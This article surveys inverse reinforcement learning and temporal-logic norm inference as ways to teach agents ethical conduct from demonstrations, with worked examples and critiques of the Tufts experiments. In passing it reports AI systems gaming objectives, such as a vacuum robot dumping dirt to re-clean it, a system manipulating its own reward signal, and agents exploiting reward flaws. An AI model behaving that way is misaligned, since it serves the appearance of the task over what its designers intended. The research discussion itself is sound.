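# Learning norms or inferring rewards: two ways to train ethical agents from observed behavior

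## Learning conduct from observation, and the case for inferring rewards

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that tries to build artificial agents whose behavior people can accept. Much of that behavior consists of following norms, such as waiting your turn, paying before you leave, and not touching a patient who has asked you not to. Human values are too complicated to program by hand, and they may change over time. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) start from this common worry in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the law as a hard case. Nobody can yet write a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that covers a whole body of law. Even a literal rendering would work badly, because legislators write for readers who share background values and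 will apply the text flexibly.

Perhaps an agent (the apprentice) could learn how to behave by watching another (the demonstrator). The apprentice might look for a reward function, a numerical scoring of events under which the demonstrator's behavior makes sense. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Or it might look for an explicit rule that the demonstrator seems to follow, which Kasenberg and colleagues at Tufts University call norm inference. They compared the two methods and favored norm inference, but their argument is hard to follow without first understanding IRL, the older method.

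### States, actions and rewards

Both methods describe behavior with the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). One example, borrowed from *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), is a small shop with a trinket on a shelf. A customer can pick the trinket up, put it down, buy it or leave. The state at any moment consists of where the trinket is, whether the customer has paid for it and whether the customer is still inside.

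An MDP consists of a finite set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state, and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the shop most transitions are certain. Chance comes in when a customer walks out without paying, because the shop sometimes catches the thief. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's goal is to maximize the discounted sum

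$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that lies two steps ahead counts as 8.1.

A trajectory is a record of the states an agent was in and the action it took in each. For example, an agent picks up a trinket when it is on the shelf, buys it when it is in hand, and leaves when it is paid for. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state.

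In a Markov decision process, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward is Markovian if it too depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. A penalty for leaving with unpaid goods is Markovian here because the state records payment. A bonus on leaving for having greeted the shopkeeper at the door would not be Markovian unless the designer added a record of the greeting to the state. For any Markovian reward, at least one optimal policy chooses actions from the present state alone, without memory of earlier ones. This simplifies computation, but the Tufts researchers later raised it as an objection because some norms depend on history.

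### Working backward from behavior

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with a set of trajectories and a Markov decision process (MDP) that lacks a reward function, and searches for a reward function under which those trajectories are optimal or close to it. The learner can then plan with the inferred reward as if a designer had supplied it.

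Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterizing every reward function that fits a given policy. Jordan Alexander sets out their result in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Label the demonstrator's chosen action in each state $a_1$, let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $R$ list the reward of each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

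$$P_{a_1}V \geq P_a V \quad \text{in every state, where } V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

Here $V$ lists the long-run value of each state if the demonstrator keeps acting as usual. The inequality requires that, in every state, a single departure from the usual action does no better than the usual action.

If $R$ is zero everywhere, every inequality holds, because $0 \geq 0$. An agent that gets no reward whatever it does is always behaving optimally, so the zero reward function is consistent with all behavior. More plausible alternatives cause more trouble. For example, a customer who always leaves with the trinket without paying may like trinkets or may like stealing. Both rewards fit the record perfectly, and they predict different behavior only in a shop that gives the trinket away.

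Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as does "potential shaping", which adds bonuses and penalties that in effect cancel over a whole trajectory. Other differences change the best policy, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached. Those states are a concern when training ethical agents, because well-behaved demonstrators avoid situations that their norms forbid. One remedy is to ask people to compare outcomes directly, which takes effort on their part.

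Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the candidate rewards. First, they favored the reward that puts the largest gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, and they capped the size of rewards so that the gap could not grow without limit. Second, they favored small rewards, which in practice leaves most states with none. Both rules fit into a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. They are sensible preferences about explanations, but they don't guarantee that the demonstrator's real motive is simple.

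Usually the apprentice has only some of the demonstrator's trajectories, not the complete policy. For this case Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed. Their algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator earns more reward than that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies compared with the demonstrator, and repeats.

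Maximum-entropy IRL settles the ambiguity differently. Pieter Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that an apprentice earns as much as its demonstrator if it matches the demonstrator's average feature counts, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. The catch is that many patterns of behavior match. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the probability distribution over paths that matches the counts and otherwise commits itself to as little as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path $\zeta$ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ is

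$$P(\zeta \mid \theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. A demonstrator who blunders is therefore improbable rather than impossible, which suits human data. Learning consists of adjusting $\theta$ until the model's expected feature counts equal the ones in the data.

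Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records that covered more than 100,000 miles. They modeled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states and used 22 features to describe road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method and 72.4% for a baseline that picked the fastest route. The gain is solid but moderate, and it measures how well the model predicted the drivers' routes, not whether they drove considerately.

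### Why rewards appeal

Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward function instead of copying the policy because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy is tied to the environment in which it works. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Russell's point that even slight changes, such as noisier transitions, can disrupt it, while a description of the agent's goal remains useful. The taxi study relied on this. Each destination makes a slightly different MDP, and Ziebart and colleagues learned one set of weights for all of them, whereas a list of turns to the airport would not have helped a driver reach the station.

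Russell, Dewey and Tegmark extended the idea to human values in general. Their article grew out of a 2015 conference and was the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They argue that explicit specification breaks down in broad domains, for the reasons the example of law shows, and that small specifications go wrong too. Their example, from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again. They add that under plain reinforcement learning, a capable enough system might manipulate its own reward signal instead of doing the task. Systems that acquire values while running might avoid both problems, and they suggest in a single sentence that IRL "may offer a viable approach", then list other options. The Tufts group responded to this suggestion with two papers.

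Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), from Brown University, gave a fuller defense in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. They reviewed systems that reason from rules, including a robot by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (a co-author of the Tufts papers). Before obeying an instruction, the robot checks a list of conditions, including whether the task would violate a normative principle. Abel and colleagues objected that such a robot cannot reason about a principle nobody has encoded, and cannot act sensibly when it is unsure which principles hold.

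"Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making" proposed treating the right ethical utility function as a hidden fact about the world. It models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent never sees the full state and has to form beliefs about it from observations. The best policy takes into account what an action would reveal as well as what it would achieve. In Cake or Death, a toy problem from Stuart Armstrong, an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, that baking a cake is ethical (worth 1) or that killing three people is (worth 3). Baking at once has an expected value of 0.5, and killing at once has 1.5. Asking first and then doing the right thing is worth 2, so the agent asks. Armstrong had worried that an agent that keeps revising its objective might benefit from staying ignorant. In the POMDP version, the objective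 is fixed and only the agent's beliefs about it change.

Their second problem, Burning Room, is more realistic and less tidy. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot but carries a 5% risk that the object burns. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire, but their figures only partly support this. They value the long route at 5.7 whichever the owner prefers. Asking first yields at most 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.0 if the owner prefers the object, which averages 5.6 at even odds. Asking is therefore better only if the robot already puts the probability that the owner prefers the object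 above about 62%. This does not undermine the framework, which is designed to weigh the penalty for asking. A larger gap is that "ask" stands in for the whole process of learning what people value. Abel and colleagues call it an abstraction and expect IRL and learning from human feedback to fill it in.

Most of that work has since shifted to feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's outputs, and the rankings are used to train it further. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, place RLHF and IRL at one end of a scale, with hand-written rules at the other. They credit RLHF with making language models less toxic without anyone having to define toxicity for every possible sentence. They also list weaknesses of bottom-up learning, such as poisoned data and agents that exploit flaws in the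 reward, and they favor combining the two approaches.

By 2026, using reinforcement learning to build moral agents was a recognizable trend. As Knoks and Slavkovik interpret it in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the trend rests on the idea that moral good is one more goal a user can specify, so a reward function can express it. In one project they discuss, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used IRL to teach Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, from demonstrations that spared them, although the game awards 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. A second policy pursued the score, and another component chose between the two policies at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the trend as a whole uses a single number to represent many different moral reasons.

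### Learning from a shoplifter

Everything so far assumes a demonstrator worth learning from. Arnold and colleagues use their shop example to show what happens without one. The customer is now an artificial agent with 50 dollars. The trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. Each moment in the shop reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and getting caught stealing reduces it by 100. Buying therefore nets about 30. Stealing nets about 60 minus 100 times the probability of getting caught, which beats buying whenever that probability is below roughly 30%. At 5%, stealing nets about 55. A reinforcement learner will quickly learn to steal, and an apprentice that applies IRL to its behavior will learn to steal too. Arnold and colleagues don't run a simulation, but the arithmetic is enough to support their argument.

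This is a weak argument against IRL in particular, as they half concede, because any method of learning morality by observation has the same problem. An apprentice that looked for rules would watch the same thief and infer a rule of leaving without paying. Their objection to IRL specifically is that its opacity makes a badly taught agent difficult to retrain by other means, such as talking to it.

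Stuart Russell's later work gives a different reply, that the apprentice was never supposed to copy the demonstrator. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. A robot that sees its owner drink coffee every morning should learn to make coffee, not to drink it. Russell has also rejected the idea that alignment means installing a single universal set of values, telling Noema in *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in the field believes in one.

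*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) had already provided a formal version when the Tufts critique appeared. It defines a game in which the human's reward function scores both the human and the robot, but only the human knows that function at the start. Classical IRL assumes that the human acts optimally alone. In the cooperative game, both players do better when the human teaches the robot about the reward and the robot inquires about it.

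A robot on Russell's plan would learn from watching the thief that the thief wants the trinket. It would have no reason to want one itself, and if it also counted the shopkeeper's preferences, it would have a reason not to take one. But the cooperative game includes only one human. If that human is the thief, the formalism, taken literally, would have the robot help with the theft. The reply defeats the charge of copying, but it raises the question of how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, which is a good part of what a norm against theft is meant to settle.

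### The Tufts papers of 2017 and 2018

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* came first, at a 2017 workshop on AI, ethics and society. Along with the shoplifter, it included the group's first example of a norm that no Markovian reward can capture. It proposed a hybrid in which explicit norms constrain an agent that otherwise maximizes reward. It also mentioned a planner for conflicting norms, then under review, and suggested that an agent could learn norms from behavior by inferring the automata (simple state machines) corresponding to them.

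Kasenberg and Scheutz presented a learning algorithm the same year in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, a paper for the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018), Kasenberg and colleagues tested IRL on a demonstrator that follows a norm, and their own algorithm on demonstrators that only maximize reward.

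## The case for inferring norms written in temporal logic

Like IRL, norm inference starts from a set of trajectories and an MDP without rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues define its output as a logical statement such that an agent trying to satisfy it would behave roughly as the demonstrator did. The definition doesn't specify a logic, and the Tufts group chose linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

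### Norms as formulas

LTL formulas are built from propositions, simple statements such as "the customer has paid" that are true or false at each time step. The ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if-then) combine these statements, and four temporal operators specify when they hold.

| Operator | Meaning | An everyday norm | As a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,p$ (next) | $p$ holds at the next step | If you bump into someone, apologize at once | $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{bump} \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{apologize})$ |
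| $\mathsf{G}\,p$ (always) | $p$ holds now and at every later step | Never steal | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{steal}$ |
| $\mathsf{F}\,p$ (eventually) | $p$ holds now or at some later step | Return what you borrow | $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{borrow} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{return})$ |
| $p\,\mathsf{U}\,q$ (until) | $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds until then | Don't eat until everyone has food | $\neg\mathit{eat}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{served}$ |

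"Eventually" has no deadline, so someone who has kept a borrowed umbrella for ten years has not yet broken the third norm, and no finite record of behavior could prove that someone had broken it.

LTL also has no symbol for "ought" or "may". It describes what happens, and the Tufts group treats each formula on the agent's list as an obligation. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, grants that this is not enough for complex reasoning about duties. Neufeld also points out LTL's limits for normative reasoning in a dissertation on reinforcement learning and norms.

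### How a formula gives the agent a memory

Suppose a shop expects customers to greet the shopkeeper before they leave, which we can write as $\neg\mathit{leave}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{greet}$. A customer's position in the shop does not show whether they have greeted the shopkeeper, but an automaton with three states can keep track. It starts in *waiting* and moves to *satisfied* when the customer greets the shopkeeper, or to *violated* when the customer leaves without doing so.

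Standard software turns any LTL formula into such a machine, called a deterministic Rabin automaton. LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, which have no last step, so acceptance depends on how often the automaton enters certain states. It accepts a sequence if it enters certain states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. For example, the automaton for "the room is always eventually clean" must keep returning to a state that indicates the room is clean.

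The agent then runs the automaton alongside the MDP. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $q$ the state of the automaton. The world moves with its usual probabilities, and the automaton updates according to the propositions that are true in the new state. If action $a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$, the pair changes as follows:

$$(s,q)\;\longrightarrow\;\big(s',\,\delta(q,\mathcal{L}(s'))\big)\quad\text{with probability } P(s,a,s').$$

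Here $\mathcal{L}(s')$ is the set of propositions true in $s'$, and $\delta$ is the automaton's update rule. A memoryless policy on these pairs can depend on history in the original MDP, because $q$ summarizes that history. This is the main technical attraction of the approach, since nobody has to decide in advance which past events the agent should remember. The automaton for each candidate norm tracks the events relevant to that norm. However, the product has more states than the original MDP, three times as many if the automaton has three states.

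### Measuring how badly behavior violates a norm

A simple score would give 0 to a trajectory that satisfies the norm and 1 to any other. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, rejected it because it treats one lapse from "always $p$" the same as never doing $p$ at all. Their violation cost is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one must delete for the rest of the trajectory to satisfy the formula:

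$$\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\tau)=\min_{N}\;\sum_{t\in N}\gamma^t.$$

The minimum is taken over every set of steps $N$ whose deletion from the trajectory $\tau$ leaves a sequence that satisfies $\phi$. For example, if the norm is "always $p$", the discount factor is 0.9, and $p$ is false only at steps 1 and 3, counting from 0, then both steps must be deleted and the cost is $0.9^1+0.9^3=0.9+0.729=1.629$. The highest possible cost is $1/(1-0.9)=10$, which the algorithm assigns to any situation from which the agent can no longer satisfy the norm.

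To compute this, the algorithm gives the agent a second choice at every step, whether to keep or suspend the norm. Suspending it freezes the automaton for that step and adds a penalty of 1, discounted. Ordinary dynamic programming can then find the pattern of suspensions with the lowest total penalty.

The measure grows with the length of a violation, so its value depends on how the norm is worded. If a thief walks out at step 2, the theft scores 0.81 under a norm that forbids the act of stealing, which takes one step, but 8.1 under a norm that forbids possessing unpaid goods, because every later step also counts.

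### Searching for the norm

An apprentice that looked only for a formula the demonstrator satisfies could answer "always true", which every behavior satisfies. The zero reward causes the same trouble in IRL. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore compare the demonstrator with a policy that picks actions at random:

$$\mathrm{Obj}(\phi)=\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\text{demonstrator})-\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\text{random}).$$

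A very negative score is good because it means the demonstrator rarely violates the formula and random behavior often does. A formula that is always true scores zero.

There are two ways to compute the demonstrator's term. State-based scoring uses only the states in the record, which show what actually happened. Action-based scoring uses what the demonstrator could have expected to happen. It builds a policy from the recorded actions and computes that policy's expected violation cost. In each product state the demonstrator reached, the policy chooses evenly among the actions the demonstrator took there. In all other states, it chooses evenly among all available actions.

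LTL formulas are evaluated over infinite sequences, but recorded trajectories are finite, so the state-based score assumes that the demonstrator acted at random after the recording stopped. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this assumption is probably incorrect, but they prefer it to assuming that the demonstrator kept obeying the norm, which would make every candidate norm look better than the evidence warrants.

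The second objective is brevity, measured by the number of symbols in the formula. A genetic algorithm searches for formulas that do well on both objectives. It keeps a population of 100 formulas and swaps and mutates their parts over 50 generations. The output is the Pareto-efficient set, which contains every formula that no other formula in the run beats on both fit and length. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the choice among these formulas to the designer, who must decide how much extra fit justifies an extra symbol.

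### Two tests, SlimChance and CleaningWorld

SlimChance has two states, good and bad, and two actions. Trying leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and not trying always leads to the bad one. A demonstrator with the norm "always good" tried at every step of three ten-step trajectories and reached the good state once. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the search 20 times with each kind of scoring. Action-based scoring put "always good" in the Pareto-efficient set in all 20 runs. State-based scoring did so in only 2, and in most of the others it returned only "always false", a norm that nobody could obey. The two formulas scored nearly the same under state-based scoring because the demonstrator so rarely reached the good state that the states it visited gave little evidence of what it was trying to do.

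This is a good argument for judging agents by their choices as well as their luck, but it is an easy test of the search. The search considered only formulas that begin with "always", and SlimChance has one proposition, so there are only three possible formulas of two symbols: "always good", "always true" and "always false". In five runs the shortlist also included "always good now or at the next step", which fit better than the true norm, "always good" (−0.94 against −0.46, where lower is better). The true norm was on the shortlist in all 20 runs, but a person would still have had to pick it.

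CleaningWorld is larger, with 77 states. A robot vacuum starts with five units of dirt to remove and three units of battery, and each unit of vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of battery. Its norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, $\mathsf{G}((\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{vacuum})\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{roomClean})$. The battery was too small for that, so the robot vacuumed twice, stopped to recharge, and then resumed vacuuming.

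The search generated this formula but never reported it as a solution, because "the room is always eventually clean" is shorter (three symbols against five) and scored slightly better (−216.9 against −215.8 with state-based scoring). That formula and the even shorter "the room is always clean" appeared in all 20 runs under both kinds of scoring. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler norms describe the behavior better than the real one, since they lead to identical trajectories.

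In this room, a duty to vacuum and a duty to have a clean room lead to the same behavior. But if the robot could ask somebody else to clean, it could fulfill the second duty without fulfilling the first. Norm inference is therefore ambiguous in the same way as IRL, because many explanations fit the same record. Its advantage is that a person can read the competing explanations and see where they differ.

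Computing time is a more practical problem. The CleaningWorld test took about 5 hours 20 minutes with state-based scoring and 9 hours 9 minutes with action-based scoring. The time for each round of the cost calculation grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the approach "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They also grant that a simple reward, for the good state in one domain and a clean room in the other, would express the true norm, and that IRL could easily find it and would probably be faster. They meant the tests to show that norm inference can work. The argument that it is needed rests on later experiments with norms about consent.

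### When norms conflict

People follow many norms at once, and these can conflict. In standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, if an agent ought to do two incompatible things, it follows that it ought to do everything. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) avoids this by giving each norm a weight. At each step, the agent chooses separately whether to keep or suspend each norm, and suspending one adds a penalty equal to its weight, discounted over time. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. If several actions tie, it can choose among them to pursue rewards or other goals.

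Their example is another robot vacuum, with four norms:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Don't get damaged (weight 200).
- Don't injure people or let them come to harm (weight 40,000).

With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot waits three steps for a puddle to evaporate, because waiting carries a total penalty of $1+0.99+0.9801=2.9701$, while vacuuming the water would damage the robot and carry a penalty of 200. The robot vacuums broken glass despite the damage, because a person may walk in at any step with probability 0.125, and leaving the glass for one step therefore carries a penalty of at least $1+40{,}000\times0.125=5{,}001$.

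In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is in the other room and probably on the phone. The penalty for interrupting is $5\times0.99\times0.8=3.96$, and the penalty for never cleaning up the glass is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The total, 103.96, is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor forever.

That result depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, the same sum is about 204, and vacuuming becomes the lower-cost choice. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. One alternative, the average cost per step over an infinite future, is worse in another way because temporary violations would not count at all.

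The time and memory the method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms. If each automaton has three states, ten norms multiply the state space by 59,049, and at every step the agent must choose among 1,024 combinations of norms to keep or suspend. Humans have far more than ten norms, so this seriously limits the method as a theory of human norms.

The designers chose the weights in these scenarios. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz instead start with a list of norms and infer the weights from behavior. As Kasenberg summarizes it, the algorithm builds a policy from the demonstrator's trajectories and computes the policy that would be optimal under some trial weights. It then calculates the relative entropy between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

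Inverse norm conflict resolution is very close to IRL. On the product MDP, the weighted cost is a negative Markovian reward, and the violations correspond to the features in Ng and Russell's weighted sum. It also shares IRL's ambiguity. An observer who sees the robot wait for the puddle learns only that damage weighs more than about three times as much as a dirty room, so a ratio of 4 would fit as well as 200. The method also needs the norms in advance, while norm inference produces alternatives from which a designer should choose one. In 2018, Kasenberg listed learning a set of norms together with their weights as future work.

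### Faster ways to infer specifications

A specification is a formal statement of what a system should do, and a norm written in LTL is one kind. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) objected that the Tufts algorithm was slow even on an MDP with two states and two actions, which is the size of SlimChance. They attributed the slowness to building the full product MDP for each candidate norm.

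Their alternative borrows the maximum-entropy principle from IRL and needs only two numbers for each candidate $\varphi$. One is the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, $\bar\varphi$, and the other is the probability that random actions would satisfy it, $\tilde\varphi$. If the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, then for $n$ demonstrations

$$\Pr(\varphi\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(n\,D_{KL}(\bar\varphi\,\|\,\tilde\varphi)\big),$$

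approximately, where $D_{KL}$ is the relative entropy between the two success rates. Suppose that five demonstrations out of five satisfy two candidates, and that random behavior satisfies the first 1% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The formula favors the first by $50^5$, or about 300 million to one. The intuition is the same as at Tufts, that a good explanation is one that people rarely satisfy by accident. This version gives up the measure of how badly a trajectory fails, since each demonstration either satisfies the candidate or doesn't.

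Temporal logic also allows shortcuts in the search. If the same demonstrations satisfy a strict rule and a looser one that follows from it, the looser rule can never score higher, so the search skips it. In one test, a robot already had rules to reach a charger and avoid lava. It had to learn from five demonstrations that it must also dry off before charging if it has been in water. The program found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, and had to compute the random success rate for only 172 of them. This time isn't fairly comparable with the nine hours in CleaningWorld, because the problems differ and a hand-written grammar had already narrowed the candidates to 930.

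Two follow-ups removed some of the restrictions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, used a compact encoding of the MDP to cut running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, searched classes too large to list, such as all finite automata, by combining an existing planner with an existing program that learns automata from labeled examples. They still relied on a small set of propositions chosen beforehand.

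Other researchers learn formulas from examples already labeled good or bad. This problem is computationally hard, and *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) lists combinatorial search and an algorithm that runs on graphics processors among the best tools. An agent that observes only well-behaved people has no bad examples, so the Tufts and Berkeley methods both use random behavior instead. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) compare good and bad policies rather than single trajectories, because chance can spoil one run of a good policy. Their formulas can require that an agent deliver coffee with a probability of at least 0.9.

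Restricting the form of the formulas a learner considers saves a lot of time. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), a study of how people arrange objects, compared a narrow template for formulas with a looser one. The looser template required checking nearly ten times as many formulas and took 15 times as long, but for each participant it produced the same specification as the narrow one. The restriction helps only if the designer has guessed the right form.

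Errors in the record are harder to handle. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) use a program that allows for small corrections to each recorded trace. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four cases, the program instead inferred that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. Each answer took between 6 and 73 seconds, so speed was not the problem. As a norm, the inferred rule forbids cooling an empty room but never requires cooling an occupied one.

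The most promising recent results come from letting the learner ask questions, as Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested in 2017. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) keep a list of every formula up to a certain size that fits the examples so far. The learner picks two that classify some sequence of events differently and asks a teacher whether that sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate and often many more. With a simulated teacher and up to 5.1 million candidates, the learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every candidate. After ten initial examples, it needed 6.2 more questions on average, or 2.5 when it asked only about sequences that could occur in a given environment.

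In CleaningWorld, it might have been enough to ask one such question, whether it is acceptable for the robot to stop and recharge before the room is clean. A yes would rule out the strict vacuuming norm, and a no would rule out "always eventually clean". But the method needs a teacher who knows the answer and labels every example correctly, and an apprentice that only watches has no such teacher.

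## What happens when the demonstrator does not fit the learner's assumptions

A learner that only observes behavior can't be sure whether the demonstrator is maximizing a reward, as IRL assumes, or trying to satisfy a norm, as norm inference assumes. Kasenberg and colleagues compare the four combinations of demonstrator type and learning method.

| Apprentice's method | Demonstrator maximizes a reward | Demonstrator follows a norm |
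|---|---|---|
| IRL | Works if the reward is Markovian | Cannot represent norms that depend on history |
| Norm inference | Can still uncover properties of the behavior | Works in principle |

The paper assumes without argument that IRL can learn from a reward maximizer. It cites the 2017 tests, SlimChance and CleaningWorld, as evidence that norm inference can learn from a norm follower. The comparison is titled "Normative wager", and it resembles a bet. An apprentice that doesn't know which kind of demonstrator it has should look for norms if wrongly assuming rewards leads to much worse results than wrongly assuming norms.

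### A state with two right actions

The argument that IRL fails with norm followers goes back to an example from Arnold and colleagues with three states: left, middle and right. The agent moves to the middle from either side, and can go to either side from the middle. One norm requires an agent that has been in the left state to pass through the middle and then go right. The other requires an agent that has been in the right state to pass through the middle and then not go right. An agent that obeys both norms therefore repeats the sequence left, middle, right, middle forever.

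The right action in the middle depends on where the agent came from, which the state doesn't record. Every Markovian reward has an optimal memoryless policy, so no such reward can make alternating strictly better than all memoryless policies.

Every memoryless policy breaks the norms at least half the time, not exactly half as Arnold and colleagues say, which makes their example stronger. Suppose the agent goes right from the middle with probability $x$. In the long run it arrives from the right with probability $x$ and from the left with probability $1-x$, and it breaks a norm whenever it returns to the side it came from. Its failure rate is therefore $x^2+(1-x)^2$, which is 50% for a coin flip and 82% for $x=0.9$. An agent that always goes right succeeds only on its first pass, and an agent that always goes left never succeeds.

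One fix is to split the middle state in two, according to where the agent came from. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting" and object that IRL provides no way to identify which states need splitting.

### The consent experiment

Kasenberg and colleagues chose a more realistic case, a robot that looks after a sick person. The robot should give care exactly when the person wants it, but the person only signals occasionally. At each step the person consents with probability 0.1, withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so there are six states. The robot has two actions, to give care or not.

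In each of 500 trials, a planner that followed the norm produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps, and a standard IRL program inferred a reward from them. The resulting policy then ran for another 30 trajectories of 30 steps. In every trial, it chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of the steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues explain this by saying that the desired behavior is non-Markovian, because the right action depends on the last signal and the state shows a signal only while it occurs. They overlooked a policy that their own definitions allow:

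- If the person consents, give care.
- If the person withdraws consent, don't.
- If there is no signal, do the same as at the previous step.

This policy is memoryless because the state records whether the robot has just given care. After the first signal, the robot gives care exactly when the last signal was consent. The norm as written in LTL requires nothing before the first signal, so the robot never breaks it.

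A Markovian reward can express this policy too. One such reward gives the robot one point when it takes the action listed above and nothing when it takes the other. Only the listed policy earns a point at every step, so it is the only optimal policy. The paper defines rewards over a state, an action and the next state, so this reward fits its definition.

The choice of features is the likelier cause of the failure. The IRL program had one feature per state and none for actions, which suggests that the inferred reward depended only on states. In this problem, the next state depends on the robot's action and on chance, but not on the current state. If rewards depend only on states, the same action is therefore best in every state, so the best policy is either always to give care or never to give it. Either policy is wrong about half the time, because the person is equally likely to consent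 or withdraw. With 900 steps per trial, chance would spread the results of 500 trials over roughly 35% to 65%, close to the experiment's results.

Standard definitions of the IRL reward differ. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) defines it on states alone, while *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it on states and actions. The experiment exposes a weakness of the states-only definition, but it does not show that Markovian rewards cannot express the norm.

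The argument would hold with one small change, which is to stop recording the robot's last action in the state. The robot would then have to guess on the 80% of steps without a signal, and even the best memoryless policy would be wrong about 40% of the time. The memoryless policy for the original problem is also fragile, because a robot that gave care once by mistake would keep giving it until the next signal, five steps later on average.

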